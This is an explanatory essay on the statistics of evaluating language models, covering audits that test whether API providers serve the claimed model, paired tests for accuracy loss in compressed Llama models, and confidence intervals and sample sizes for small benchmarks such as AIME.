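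A company could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of requests went to a substitute, the MMD test did no better than chance. Later researchers have tried to get more from each request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one response from the service for each prompt and finds its rank among several responses from the reference. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each prompt separately, then combines the p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest. This helps catch a company that recognises some of the audit's prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

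### Large output shifts with little change in accuracy

A program can check answers to HumanEval problems, so Gao's group could compare the output shifts with differences in accuracy. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1 8B on the 20 problems.

| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | Tests that rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | 10% | 67% |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | 2% | 39% |
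| Azure | 29% | 72% |
| Together | 27% | 66% |
| Deepinfra | 19% | 64% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 68% |
| Amazon | 100% | 52% |
| Groq | 98% | 26% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 6% |

Among the four services with rejection rates near 100%, accuracy ranged from 1 point above that of the 32-bit weights to 61 points below it. Fireworks' output had clearly shifted, but its accuracy was almost the same as that of the 32-bit weights. Azure's version passed the audit, although its accuracy differed from that of the 32-bit weights by more than Fireworks' did.

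Whether a service is better or worse can also depend on the reference. Amazon's version was 15 points below the 32-bit weights and 13 points above the 16-bit ones, and the audit treated both as legitimate references. The 28-point gap between the two references is surprisingly large for a routine change in precision, and some quirk of the set-up may be responsible. The 32-bit weights also failed the test against themselves 10% of the time, although the researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1%. That is still far below the 50% that triggered a flag.

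Across pairs of versions, the MMD correlated moderately with the size of the gap in accuracy, with a straight-line fit accounting for about 39% of the variation in the gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a high MMD but a small gap because both versions were bad in different ways. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect programs and scored 6%, while the 4-bit version wrote nonsense and scored 0%.

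MMD correlates with the absolute gap in accuracy, so it can't predict which version is better. There is also less evidence for the correlation than the number of pairs suggests, because each version appears in many pairs and all the accuracies come from the same 20 problems. Gao and colleagues recommend examining the output by hand when the MMD is large, particularly for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. This seems sensible, but a small MMD is weaker evidence that accuracy hasn't changed, because a model can lose accuracy when only a few decisive tokens change, as with the service that always answers "It is 54".

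### Adding a tolerance

A test for identical output can also flag trivial differences. Companies run the same model on different chips and software, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the MMD between two copies of one model could be quite large even when one came from a reputable provider. It concluded that such tests can't be fully trusted. *API-TAIL* (2026) responds by widening the null hypothesis to let an honest company choose its own temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), hidden instructions and software. The audit must keep its false-alarm rate at or below 10% for every honest endpoint in the evaluation.

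In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) let the auditor set a tolerance, ε. The auditor first chooses a behaviour, such as toxicity, and a program that scores each completion for it from 0 to 1. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new models' score distributions is at most ε. The researchers define this distance using a family of small neural networks, each of which converts a score into another number. The distance is the largest difference that any of these networks can produce between its average output on the old model's scores and its average output on the new model's scores.

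This changes the question from whether a behaviour differs at all to whether it differs by more than an auditor is willing to accept. The answer depends on ε, as one of their experiments shows. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose. They then tested each of the five models with tolerances between 0.0038 and 0.076. The lower figure is the distance produced by changing Llama's sampling settings, and the higher is the distance to a version trained to refuse fewer requests. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five models every time. As the tolerance approached a model's true distance from the original, the test flagged that model less often.

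To show that a change is smaller than ε, an auditor would have to make "the change is at least ε" the null hypothesis and reject it.

Adding a tolerance doesn't make the test distinguish improvement from decline either. In another experiment, the researchers scored translations from English into Spanish and French using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. They set the tolerance, ε, to the distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama's prompts, which had raised its average score from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. After only 100 samples, the test flagged a change in nearly every run, although the change was a large improvement.

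### Testing every day

A company that checks a model daily at the 0.05 level, with fresh samples each time, should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Checking after every new observation can also cause frequent false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated the monitoring of systems whose output another model grades. It ran an ordinary significance test on a moving window of recent results after each new observation, a procedure it describes as the industry standard. On two datasets, this raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

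Richter's test avoids the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money. For each new prompt, the old model's completion gets a score b and the new model's gets b′, and the bettor's money is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Here φ is a network from the chosen family, trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. Its training does not include the current scores, so the bettor places the bet before knowing the result. If the true distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the bettor can't expect to make a profit. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the bettor's money after every prompt, stop at any time and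 raise the alarm at 20 units, with an overall chance of a false alarm of at most 5%.

Suppose that the numerator is 1.03 for every prompt. The bettor reaches 20 units after 102 prompts with no tolerance, and after 154 with ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.03, the bettor slowly loses money and the alarm never sounds. In practice the gains vary between prompts, but larger changes still take fewer prompts to detect. The method needs a program that can score the behaviour, and Richter's group warn that it isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

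Cost is another obstacle to frequent testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reduces each request to a one-letter prompt, "x", and a one-token reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method averages them over repeated requests and compares two periods with a permutation test.

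They tried this on 290 altered versions of five open models and summarised the results with AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a comparison involving an altered model than to one between two samples from the same model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMD on completions | 0.670 | $146 |
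| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The 95% intervals for the log-probability and algebra methods overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities is that they cost less. They could also reveal a single step of fine-tuning, a change that few users would notice.

The group then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven companies. They couldn't verify the changes independently, so they reported only jumps far outside each endpoint's usual variation. Of the companies they contacted, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text.

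Most APIs don't return log-probabilities. To detect changes in these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and visibly alter the replies. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters.

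In laboratory tests, the same method also detected a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87. An alarm could therefore mean that a company has replaced the model or made a change too small to affect anyone's work. The earlier log-probability study recommends using cheap monitoring to decide when to run a fuller investigation. For a user who depends on correct answers, that investigation would mean giving both versions the same questions and grading the results.

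## Testing whether compressed Llama models lost accuracy

When two versions of a model answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question can detect a change that is unclear from the two overall scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to decide whether compressed models had lost accuracy. The Amazon researchers point out that most studies of compression report only the two accuracies, without estimating how much of the gap could be due to chance.

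One test compared Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with a version that had a compressed cache. As an LLM generates text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. This cache takes up a lot of memory. The compressed version used 8 bits instead of 16 for each number in the cache and left the model's weights unchanged. On 25,282 questions, accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a loss of 0.79 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

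### A coin toss for every flip

Each question has one of four outcomes.

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed version right | d = 9,487 | c = 1,042 |
| Compressed version wrong | b = 1,241 | a = 13,512 |

The original got b + d questions right and the compressed version got c + d. Subtracting one from the other cancels d, so the loss in accuracy is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of questions. The loss comes entirely from the 2,283 flips, because the two versions had the same result on the other 22,999 questions.

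Suppose that the two versions have the same true accuracy on the question population. A randomly drawn question is then as likely to flip from right to wrong as from wrong to right, because any imbalance would make one version more accurate. Given that a question has flipped, the chance that the compressed version is the one that failed is therefore exactly 1/2. The n = b + c flips behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of at least b heads:

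p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of n.

Another compressed version of the same model, with 8-bit weights, answered 1,192 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. It missed 17 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 4 that the original had missed. There are 5,985 + 1,330 + 210 + 21 + 1 = 7,547 ways to get 17 or more heads in 21 coin tosses. Dividing by the 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible sequences gives a p-value of 0.0036. For the compressed cache, 2,283 tosses would produce 1,141.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 23.9. The observed 1,241 is more than four standard deviations above that average, and the p-value is 0.000017.

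The statistician Quinn McNemar published an approximate form of this test in 1947. Kübler's group uses the exact binomial probabilities and makes the test one-sided, so only a loss of accuracy counts as evidence. The one-sided test roughly halves the p-value when accuracy has fallen, but it cannot show that a model has improved.

### How pairing reduces the error

An analyst who had only the two accuracies might treat them as independent and add their variances. For the compressed cache, that gives a standard error of 0.44 points for the difference and raises the one-sided p-value from 0.000017 to about 0.04.

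That calculation allows for the possibility that one version got easier questions, which can't happen when both get the same set. In a paired comparison, each question contributes +1 if only the original version answered it correctly, −1 if only the compressed version did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of that number is P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)², where P_b and P_c are the probabilities of the two kinds of flip. If the true accuracies are equal, the second term is zero and the variance equals the flip rate, so the standard error is √(0.0903/25,282), or 0.19 points. For a model that gets half the questions right and flips on 10% of them, the independent formula overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

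The binomial calculation still assumes that questions flip independently, which is far from true of repeated runs on the same question. If an evaluator asks every question ten times and counts each attempt as a new question, the p-value shrinks even though the sample of questions is no larger. Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's attempts on each question, then run a permutation test that randomly swaps the two averages. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares compressed coding agents on 115 problems with three runs each. It reports one test on all 345 pairs of runs and another that treats each problem as a single unit. No gap in accuracy was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

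### Flips without any compression

Flips can occur even when a model is undamaged. The Amazon group ran the original 8B model again with the same command, then with different serving software, on one graphics processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. None of these changes should affect the answers, because the researchers had turned off random word choice. Yet 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions flipped.

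These flips are caused by rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Then (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. An LLM performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on the processor, the software and which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In the simple rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were in MATH, where the model writes out a solution and one changed token can alter everything after it.

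These flips were nearly balanced. In the rerun, 163 answers changed from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. None of the four harmless changes came close to causing a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

Noise varies with the set-up. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, restarted servers for two models that choose among fixed options and compared their choices on 2,400 questions. No choices changed with the program llama.cpp, but between 0 and 22 changed with vLLM, depending on the model and the number format. A flip rate measured on one laboratory's servers therefore doesn't reliably predict the noise on another's.

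### Three ways to combine six benchmarks

The 25,282 questions came from six benchmarks, which ranged in size from 541 to 12,032 questions. Kübler's group proposes three ways to reach a single conclusion across all six.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and runs a single coin-toss test on the totals. It works best when the drop in accuracy is spread evenly across benchmarks, but a large benchmark whose losses and gains balance can hide a drop on a small one.

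The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. It then repeatedly simulates fair coin tosses for every benchmark and keeps the highest value from each simulation. The p-value is the share of simulations whose highest value is at least as large as the observed one. This test is best at finding damage confined to one benchmark.

Fisher's method takes the p-value for each benchmark and multiplies the sum of the p-values' natural logarithms by −2. If the T benchmarks are independent and there is no true accuracy loss on any of them, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. In simulations, Fisher's method was a compromise between the other two methods.

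| Version | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, FP8 weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights (w8a16) | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 |
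| 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations (w8a8) | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

(FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and activations are the numbers that the model calculates as it runs. The 70B results leave out MATH because a mismatch in how the software read the answers put even the original model's score near zero.)

A statistically significant drop in accuracy doesn't prove that compression caused it. Accuracy fell from 57% to 18% for a 4-bit version of the 70B model, but the drop was much less severe when the researchers spot-checked the model in different serving software. They suspect a bug in vLLM.

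According to the abstract, the tests can confidently attribute a loss of only 0.3 points to real degradation. That seems too strong. The claim rests on the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, which got 453 questions wrong that the original got right, and 395 right that the original got wrong. The 95% interval for its loss runs from about 0.005 to 0.57 points. The lowest of the three p-values is 0.025, or 0.075 after multiplying by three to correct for running three tests.

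### The model that two tests flagged

The researchers call a loss statistically significant if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. Under this rule, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 15%, but it was usually lower in their simulations because the three tests tend to agree.

The rule flags w8a16, the version with 8-bit weights, even though its accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. Chance could easily produce its 577 losses and 549 gains, and the pooled p-value is 0.21. But the other two tests give p-values of about 0.013, which stay below 0.05 when multiplied by three.

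Most of the evidence comes from the 21 flips on GPQA. The largest-drop test selects that benchmark, and Fisher's p-value would rise to about 0.17 without it, so the two low p-values largely reflect the same evidence. The paper's main experiment also included 17 comparisons, ten of which might involve no real loss: the four harmless changes, the five compressed versions that passed, and w8a16 itself. With a false-alarm rate of 5% to 15% for each, roughly one false alarm among the ten would be unsurprising.

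But an appendix gives further evidence that w8a16 lost accuracy. The researchers also tested two compressed 8B models on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by its overlap with a list of correct ones. The average score of what appears to be the w8a16 model (the paper prints "w816") fell from 59.22% to 58.21% (p = 0.0014). It therefore seems likely that the model lost a little accuracy on some tasks, even though its average loss over the six benchmarks is close to zero.

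Splitting a benchmark into its subjects would change the largest-drop and Fisher p-values but not the pooled one. An analyst could therefore make a significant p-value more likely by choosing the groups after seeing the results.

Passing the tests does not prove equal accuracy, so Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends choosing in advance a margin of change small enough to ignore, then checking whether the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within it. The FP8 version of the 8B model would pass with a margin of half a point on this mix of questions, since its interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.35 points. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none was based on a numerical margin set beforehand.

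### Whether flips measure damage

Kübler's group wrote partly in response to Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, who argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that counting flips can detect damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. Dutta's group, at Microsoft Research, compressed several Llama 2 and Yi models and found that accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points while 5% or more of the answers flipped. They distinguished capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which measure how much a compressed model differs from the original. They preferred distance metrics because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement.

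They argue that losses and gains nearly balance because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. A small disturbance is most likely to change an answer when the top two options have similar probabilities. Compressing Llama-2 70B to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but enough did to offset most of the losses.

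Kübler and colleagues object that Dutta's group overlooked the flips that occur without compression, and that a 2-point loss is far from negligible when a sample is large enough to detect 0.79. They also show that flips can be a misleading alarm. On the 8B model, the FP8 version and the compressed cache had nearly identical flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy. On the 70B model, the w8a8 version lost 0.61 points with a flip rate of 4.2%. As a rule of thumb, a threshold of 5% would have flagged the harmless version and missed the harmful one. (Dutta's group had used the 2% and 5% figures to describe their findings and had not proposed them as a formal test.)

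The two groups largely measure different things, because the number of flips is b + c, while the loss of accuracy depends on b − c. When many answers flip with no loss of accuracy, the result is an output shift without an accuracy shift, like some in the audit of Llama services. Among 1,707 comparisons from public records, Singh found 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original. In half of these, at least 7.2% of the questions had flipped.

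*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines a different kind of flip, a change in the most likely next token. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of tokens that flipped was typically about equal to the average total variation distance between the original's and the copy's next-token probabilities. Counting these flips is therefore useful to someone who needs the same output as before, such as a company that runs automatic checks on every new version. Felicio cautions that a copy closer to the original is not always more accurate on a task.

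An evaluator can measure how many flips restarts and software changes cause, then test whether compression causes more. Kübler's group is therefore only partly right to argue that there is no principled null hypothesis for flips because some occur anyway. When Blagojevich and Sunderland made this comparison, harmless restarts and software changes altered at most 0.92% of the choices, while 4-bit compression altered between 3.5% and 5.8%. The excess was clear for every 4-bit version they tested. This shows that the compressed models behave differently, but not that they are worse. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version got 436 answers wrong that the original had right, yet its total score was only six answers lower.

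The dispute matters most for tasks outside the benchmarks. Dutta's group thinks that flips on multiple-choice questions are a warning sign of losses in free-form writing, and tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations judged by GPT-4. Llama-2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 under six kinds of compression. These drops are suggestive, but all six are measured against the same original score, so if that score was unusually high, every compressed version would look worse by comparison. Two compressed versions of the 13B model gained about 0.3 points, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's judgments. Noise of that size could also explain several of the 70B model's losses. Dutta's group concedes that flips are only a warning and may not be followed by worse performance on a later task. Kübler's group did not repeat the MT-Bench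 comparison, so their results don't test whether flips predict losses in free-form writing.

### The result on new tasks

The loss of 0.79 points is an average over one particular mix of questions. The changes on the six benchmarks were quite different.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answers lost | Answers gained | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | −0.28 |
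| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0.00 |
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | −2.02 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | −0.71 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 16 | 20 | +0.53 |

MATH has a fifth of the questions but accounts for half of the net loss. MMLU-Pro has almost half of the questions, so it has a large influence on the average simply because it is long. If all six benchmarks had equal weight, the loss would be 0.41 points instead of 0.79. Neither figure is right for a user whose work resembles only one of these tests or none of them.

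The 95% confidence interval for the pooled loss runs from 0.42 to 1.16 points. If the six benchmarks were a random sample from a larger collection, with roughly normally distributed changes, the 95% prediction interval for the change on a seventh would run from about −2.9 to +2.0 points. That range is crude because six benchmarks are very few and some of the spread between them is chance. But it includes zero and substantial gains, even though the p-value of 0.000017 makes the loss on the tested mix look almost certain.

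Results for one pruned model in the same study differed widely between benchmarks. Its makers set half of the weights in Llama-3.1 8B to zero, then retrained the rest to imitate the output of a larger or more accurate model, a process called distillation.

The pruned model's accuracy fell by 6.3 points on MATH and 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, but rose by 5.4 points on IFEval and 8.1 on MuSR. On MuSR, 63 answers changed from right to wrong and 124 from wrong to right, a split too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. An evaluator who ran only MuSR would have correctly reported a significant improvement on it, even though the model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell by 2.6 points.

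Studies of other tasks also find that the effect of compression depends on the model. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tests whether earlier information in a prompt interferes with a model's memory for later information. With 4-bit weights, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 72.4% in Mistral 7B but rose from 57.2% to 59.5% in Phi-3.5-mini. With 8-bit weights, Phi's accuracy fell to 53.0%. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models on 67 tasks that require using software tools in Polish. The 4-bit version of an 11-billion-parameter model failed 19 tasks that the 8-bit version passed, and passed 1 that the 8-bit version failed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, those numbers were 4 and 8. A loss of 0.79 points on six English benchmarks would have been little help in predicting any of these results.

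### Questions for detection and questions for estimation

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because only flips affect the test. The quantity (b − c)/√(b + c) determines the strength of the evidence, and it contains neither a nor d. Removing questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, therefore leaves it unchanged and reduces the number of questions to run.

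To find such questions in advance, the researchers ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its choice of words. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, it was either right every time or wrong every time. After they removed these questions, 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by compressing the cache remained, as did 2,116 of the 2,472 caused by 4-bit weights. The reduced set has just over half as many questions, and if losses and gains shrink in the same proportion, the evidence is only 6% or 7% weaker.

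(The paper's counts for the reduced set are inconsistent. Removing 5,604 questions from 12,032 should leave 6,428, but the paper calculates its flip rates from 6,807. The numbers of flips don't depend on which is correct.)

The reduced set doesn't measure ordinary accuracy well because it contains only questions that the original model answers inconsistently. If all the flips were in the 6,428 remaining questions, a 1-point loss on the full benchmark would appear as a 1.9-point loss on the reduced set. Multiplying by 6,428/12,032 would correct for this only if the removed questions never flipped, but 202 of them did with the compressed cache and 356 did with 4-bit weights. The selection also depends on the original model. Another model may inconsistently answer a question that Llama always answers correctly, so each new model would need its own ten runs.

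An evaluator who needs to detect a change and also get an estimate for the full benchmark could ask all of the unstable questions and a random tenth of the stable ones, counting each stable question ten times in the average. This would add about 560 questions to the test. The estimate would still apply only to MMLU-Pro, because the weighting wouldn't make it representative of other tasks.

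## How large a gap thirty problems, or twelve thousand, can detect

The tests of compressed Llama models used 25,282 questions. Benchmarks of harder tasks often have fewer than a hundred, because difficult questions are expensive to write and check. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is a popular test of mathematical reasoning. Each contest has 15 problems and there are two a year, so a benchmark made from the 2024 contests has 30. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model that scores 33% instead of 27% has solved two more.

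### Error bars on a short test

The usual 95% interval for a score relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Thirty results may be too few for this approximation to work. If a model solves all 30 problems, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/30), or zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though the model could never fail. If it solves 29, the interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%.

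An exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead. A model with true accuracy p solves all of 30 independent problems with probability p³⁰. That probability is 2.5% when p is 88.4%, and smaller for any lower p, so the exact 95% interval after a perfect score runs from 88.4% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often normal intervals miss the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. The intervals did worse on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also did poorly.

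The normal interval fails mostly when scores are very high or very low. With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, binomial probabilities imply that a 95% normal interval contains the true accuracy 96% of the time. With a true accuracy of 90%, it does so only 81% of the time. Normal intervals are therefore least reliable on contest problems that have become easy for the best models.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but includes every accuracy p for which

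|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1−p)/n).

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy rather than from the observed score, so the standard error isn't zero after a perfect result. For a score of 30 out of 30, the 95% interval starts at 30/(30 + 1.96²), or 88.6%. When the true accuracy is 90%, Wilson intervals from 30 questions contain it 97% of the time.

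The other alternative is a Bayesian interval. The analyst starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the test results, and reports a range that contains 95% of the updated probability. After 30 correct answers out of 30, that range is 88.8% to 99.9%. The simulations slightly overstate how well this method performs, because its starting assumption matches how the researchers drew the true accuracies. When they drew the accuracies in other ways, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The Wilson interval, which makes no such assumption, also performed well.

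Miller recommends the normal approximation for a large number of questions, and Bowyer's group accept it for benchmarks with thousands. They disagree about some smaller benchmarks. Miller's worked example uses normal intervals for the 164 problems of HumanEval, which Bowyer's group would advise against. Bowyer's group decline to name a cut-off, because it would depend on the circumstances, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. That seems a good enough reason to use the Wilson interval every time for a single model's score.

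### How many questions a comparison needs

As with the compressed models, the standard error of the gap between two models that answer the same N questions is about √(flip rate/N). A gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a test to detect a true gap 80% of the time, that gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Squaring and rearranging gives

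N ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / gap².

If 30% of questions flip, detecting a 5-point gap takes 942 questions and detecting a 1-point gap takes 23,550. The next table uses the same formula to give the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, for tests of different sizes.

| Questions | 10% of questions flip | 30% of questions flip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 28 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
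| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 12,032 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The first row has no entry for 10% flips because the gap can't be larger than the flip rate. Three flips out of 30 would not be statistically significant even if they all favoured the same model, since three coin tosses come out all heads or all tails a quarter of the time. With nine flips, getting a two-sided p-value below 0.05 from the exact form of McNemar's test takes a split of at least eight to one, which is a gap of 23 points.

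A normal approximation works well enough for planning this 30-question test. If the true gap is 28 points and 30% of the questions flip, the exact test has a power of about 83%.

Miller gives a more general formula that covers partial credit and repeated attempts. In his example, the difference between two models' scores on a question has a variance of 1/9, roughly equivalent to a flip rate of 11%. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000, about thirty times as many as AIME has.

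In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a workshop paper from Princeton, Kotawala (2026) checked the formula for paired right-or-wrong scores against real results. For each of three pairs of models, he calculated the required number of questions, then 1,000 times drew that many at random from a larger benchmark and ran McNemar's test. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the draws.

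Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with standard software. Many calculators are designed for two independent samples and report the number needed in each. Users may multiply that number by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' results, to allow for the shared questions. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, the right answer is 1,028 questions, but this method gives 515 with three of the five formulas and tools he tried. A benchmark of 515 questions would detect that gap only about half the time. He doesn't claim that published studies have made this mistake.

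### Why significant gains from small tests are exaggerated

Suppose a new version of a model has a true gain of 5 points on problems like those in AIME, and 30% of the problems flip between right and wrong. With 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.3/30), or 10 points. An observed gain must be at least 19.6 points to be significant, so any significant gain would be at least 3.9 times the true gain.

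With thirty problems, the comparison has a power of only about 8%, so it seldom produces a significant result. When it does, the observed change averages about 24 points in size, and about one time in eleven it has the wrong sign, so the better model appears significantly worse.

With 942 problems, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the threshold for significance about 3.5. The test would detect the gain 80% of the time, and the significant gains would average 5.6 points, slightly more than the true gain.

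Reporting only the best of several results can exaggerate gains even when no one applies a significance test. Suppose a team tries ten training methods that have no effect, runs each model once on AIME, and publishes the best score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the ten will on average be 7.7 points above the models' true accuracy. A second run of the winning model would probably show a smaller gain or none, even if no one did anything improper.

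### Claimed gains after a retest

In early 2025, many research groups were publishing small open models with improved mathematical reasoning. Some had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. Others had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

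They first measured how much a score changes when only the seed (the number that determines a run's random choices) changes. Across 20 seeds, scores on AIME 2024 varied widely for all nine models they examined. The text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is probably the difference between the lowest and highest scores. If a model's answers to the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, and it never does in the paper's main results.

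The same model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the temperature setting moved scores by up to 15 points. A published gain of a few points could therefore arise because someone else measured the baseline on different hardware or with different settings.

For the main retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with its best settings on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and averaged its scores over ten seeds for each year. The table shows the gains of nine models over the models they were built from.

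| Starting model | Retrained model | Method | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS2 | Reinforcement | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | II-Thought | Reinforcement | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 | Reinforcement | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL | Reinforcement | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | +8.3 | +8.0 |
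| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | Reinforcement | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | Reinforcement | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | s1.1 | Supervised | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker | Supervised | +18.2 | +18.7 |

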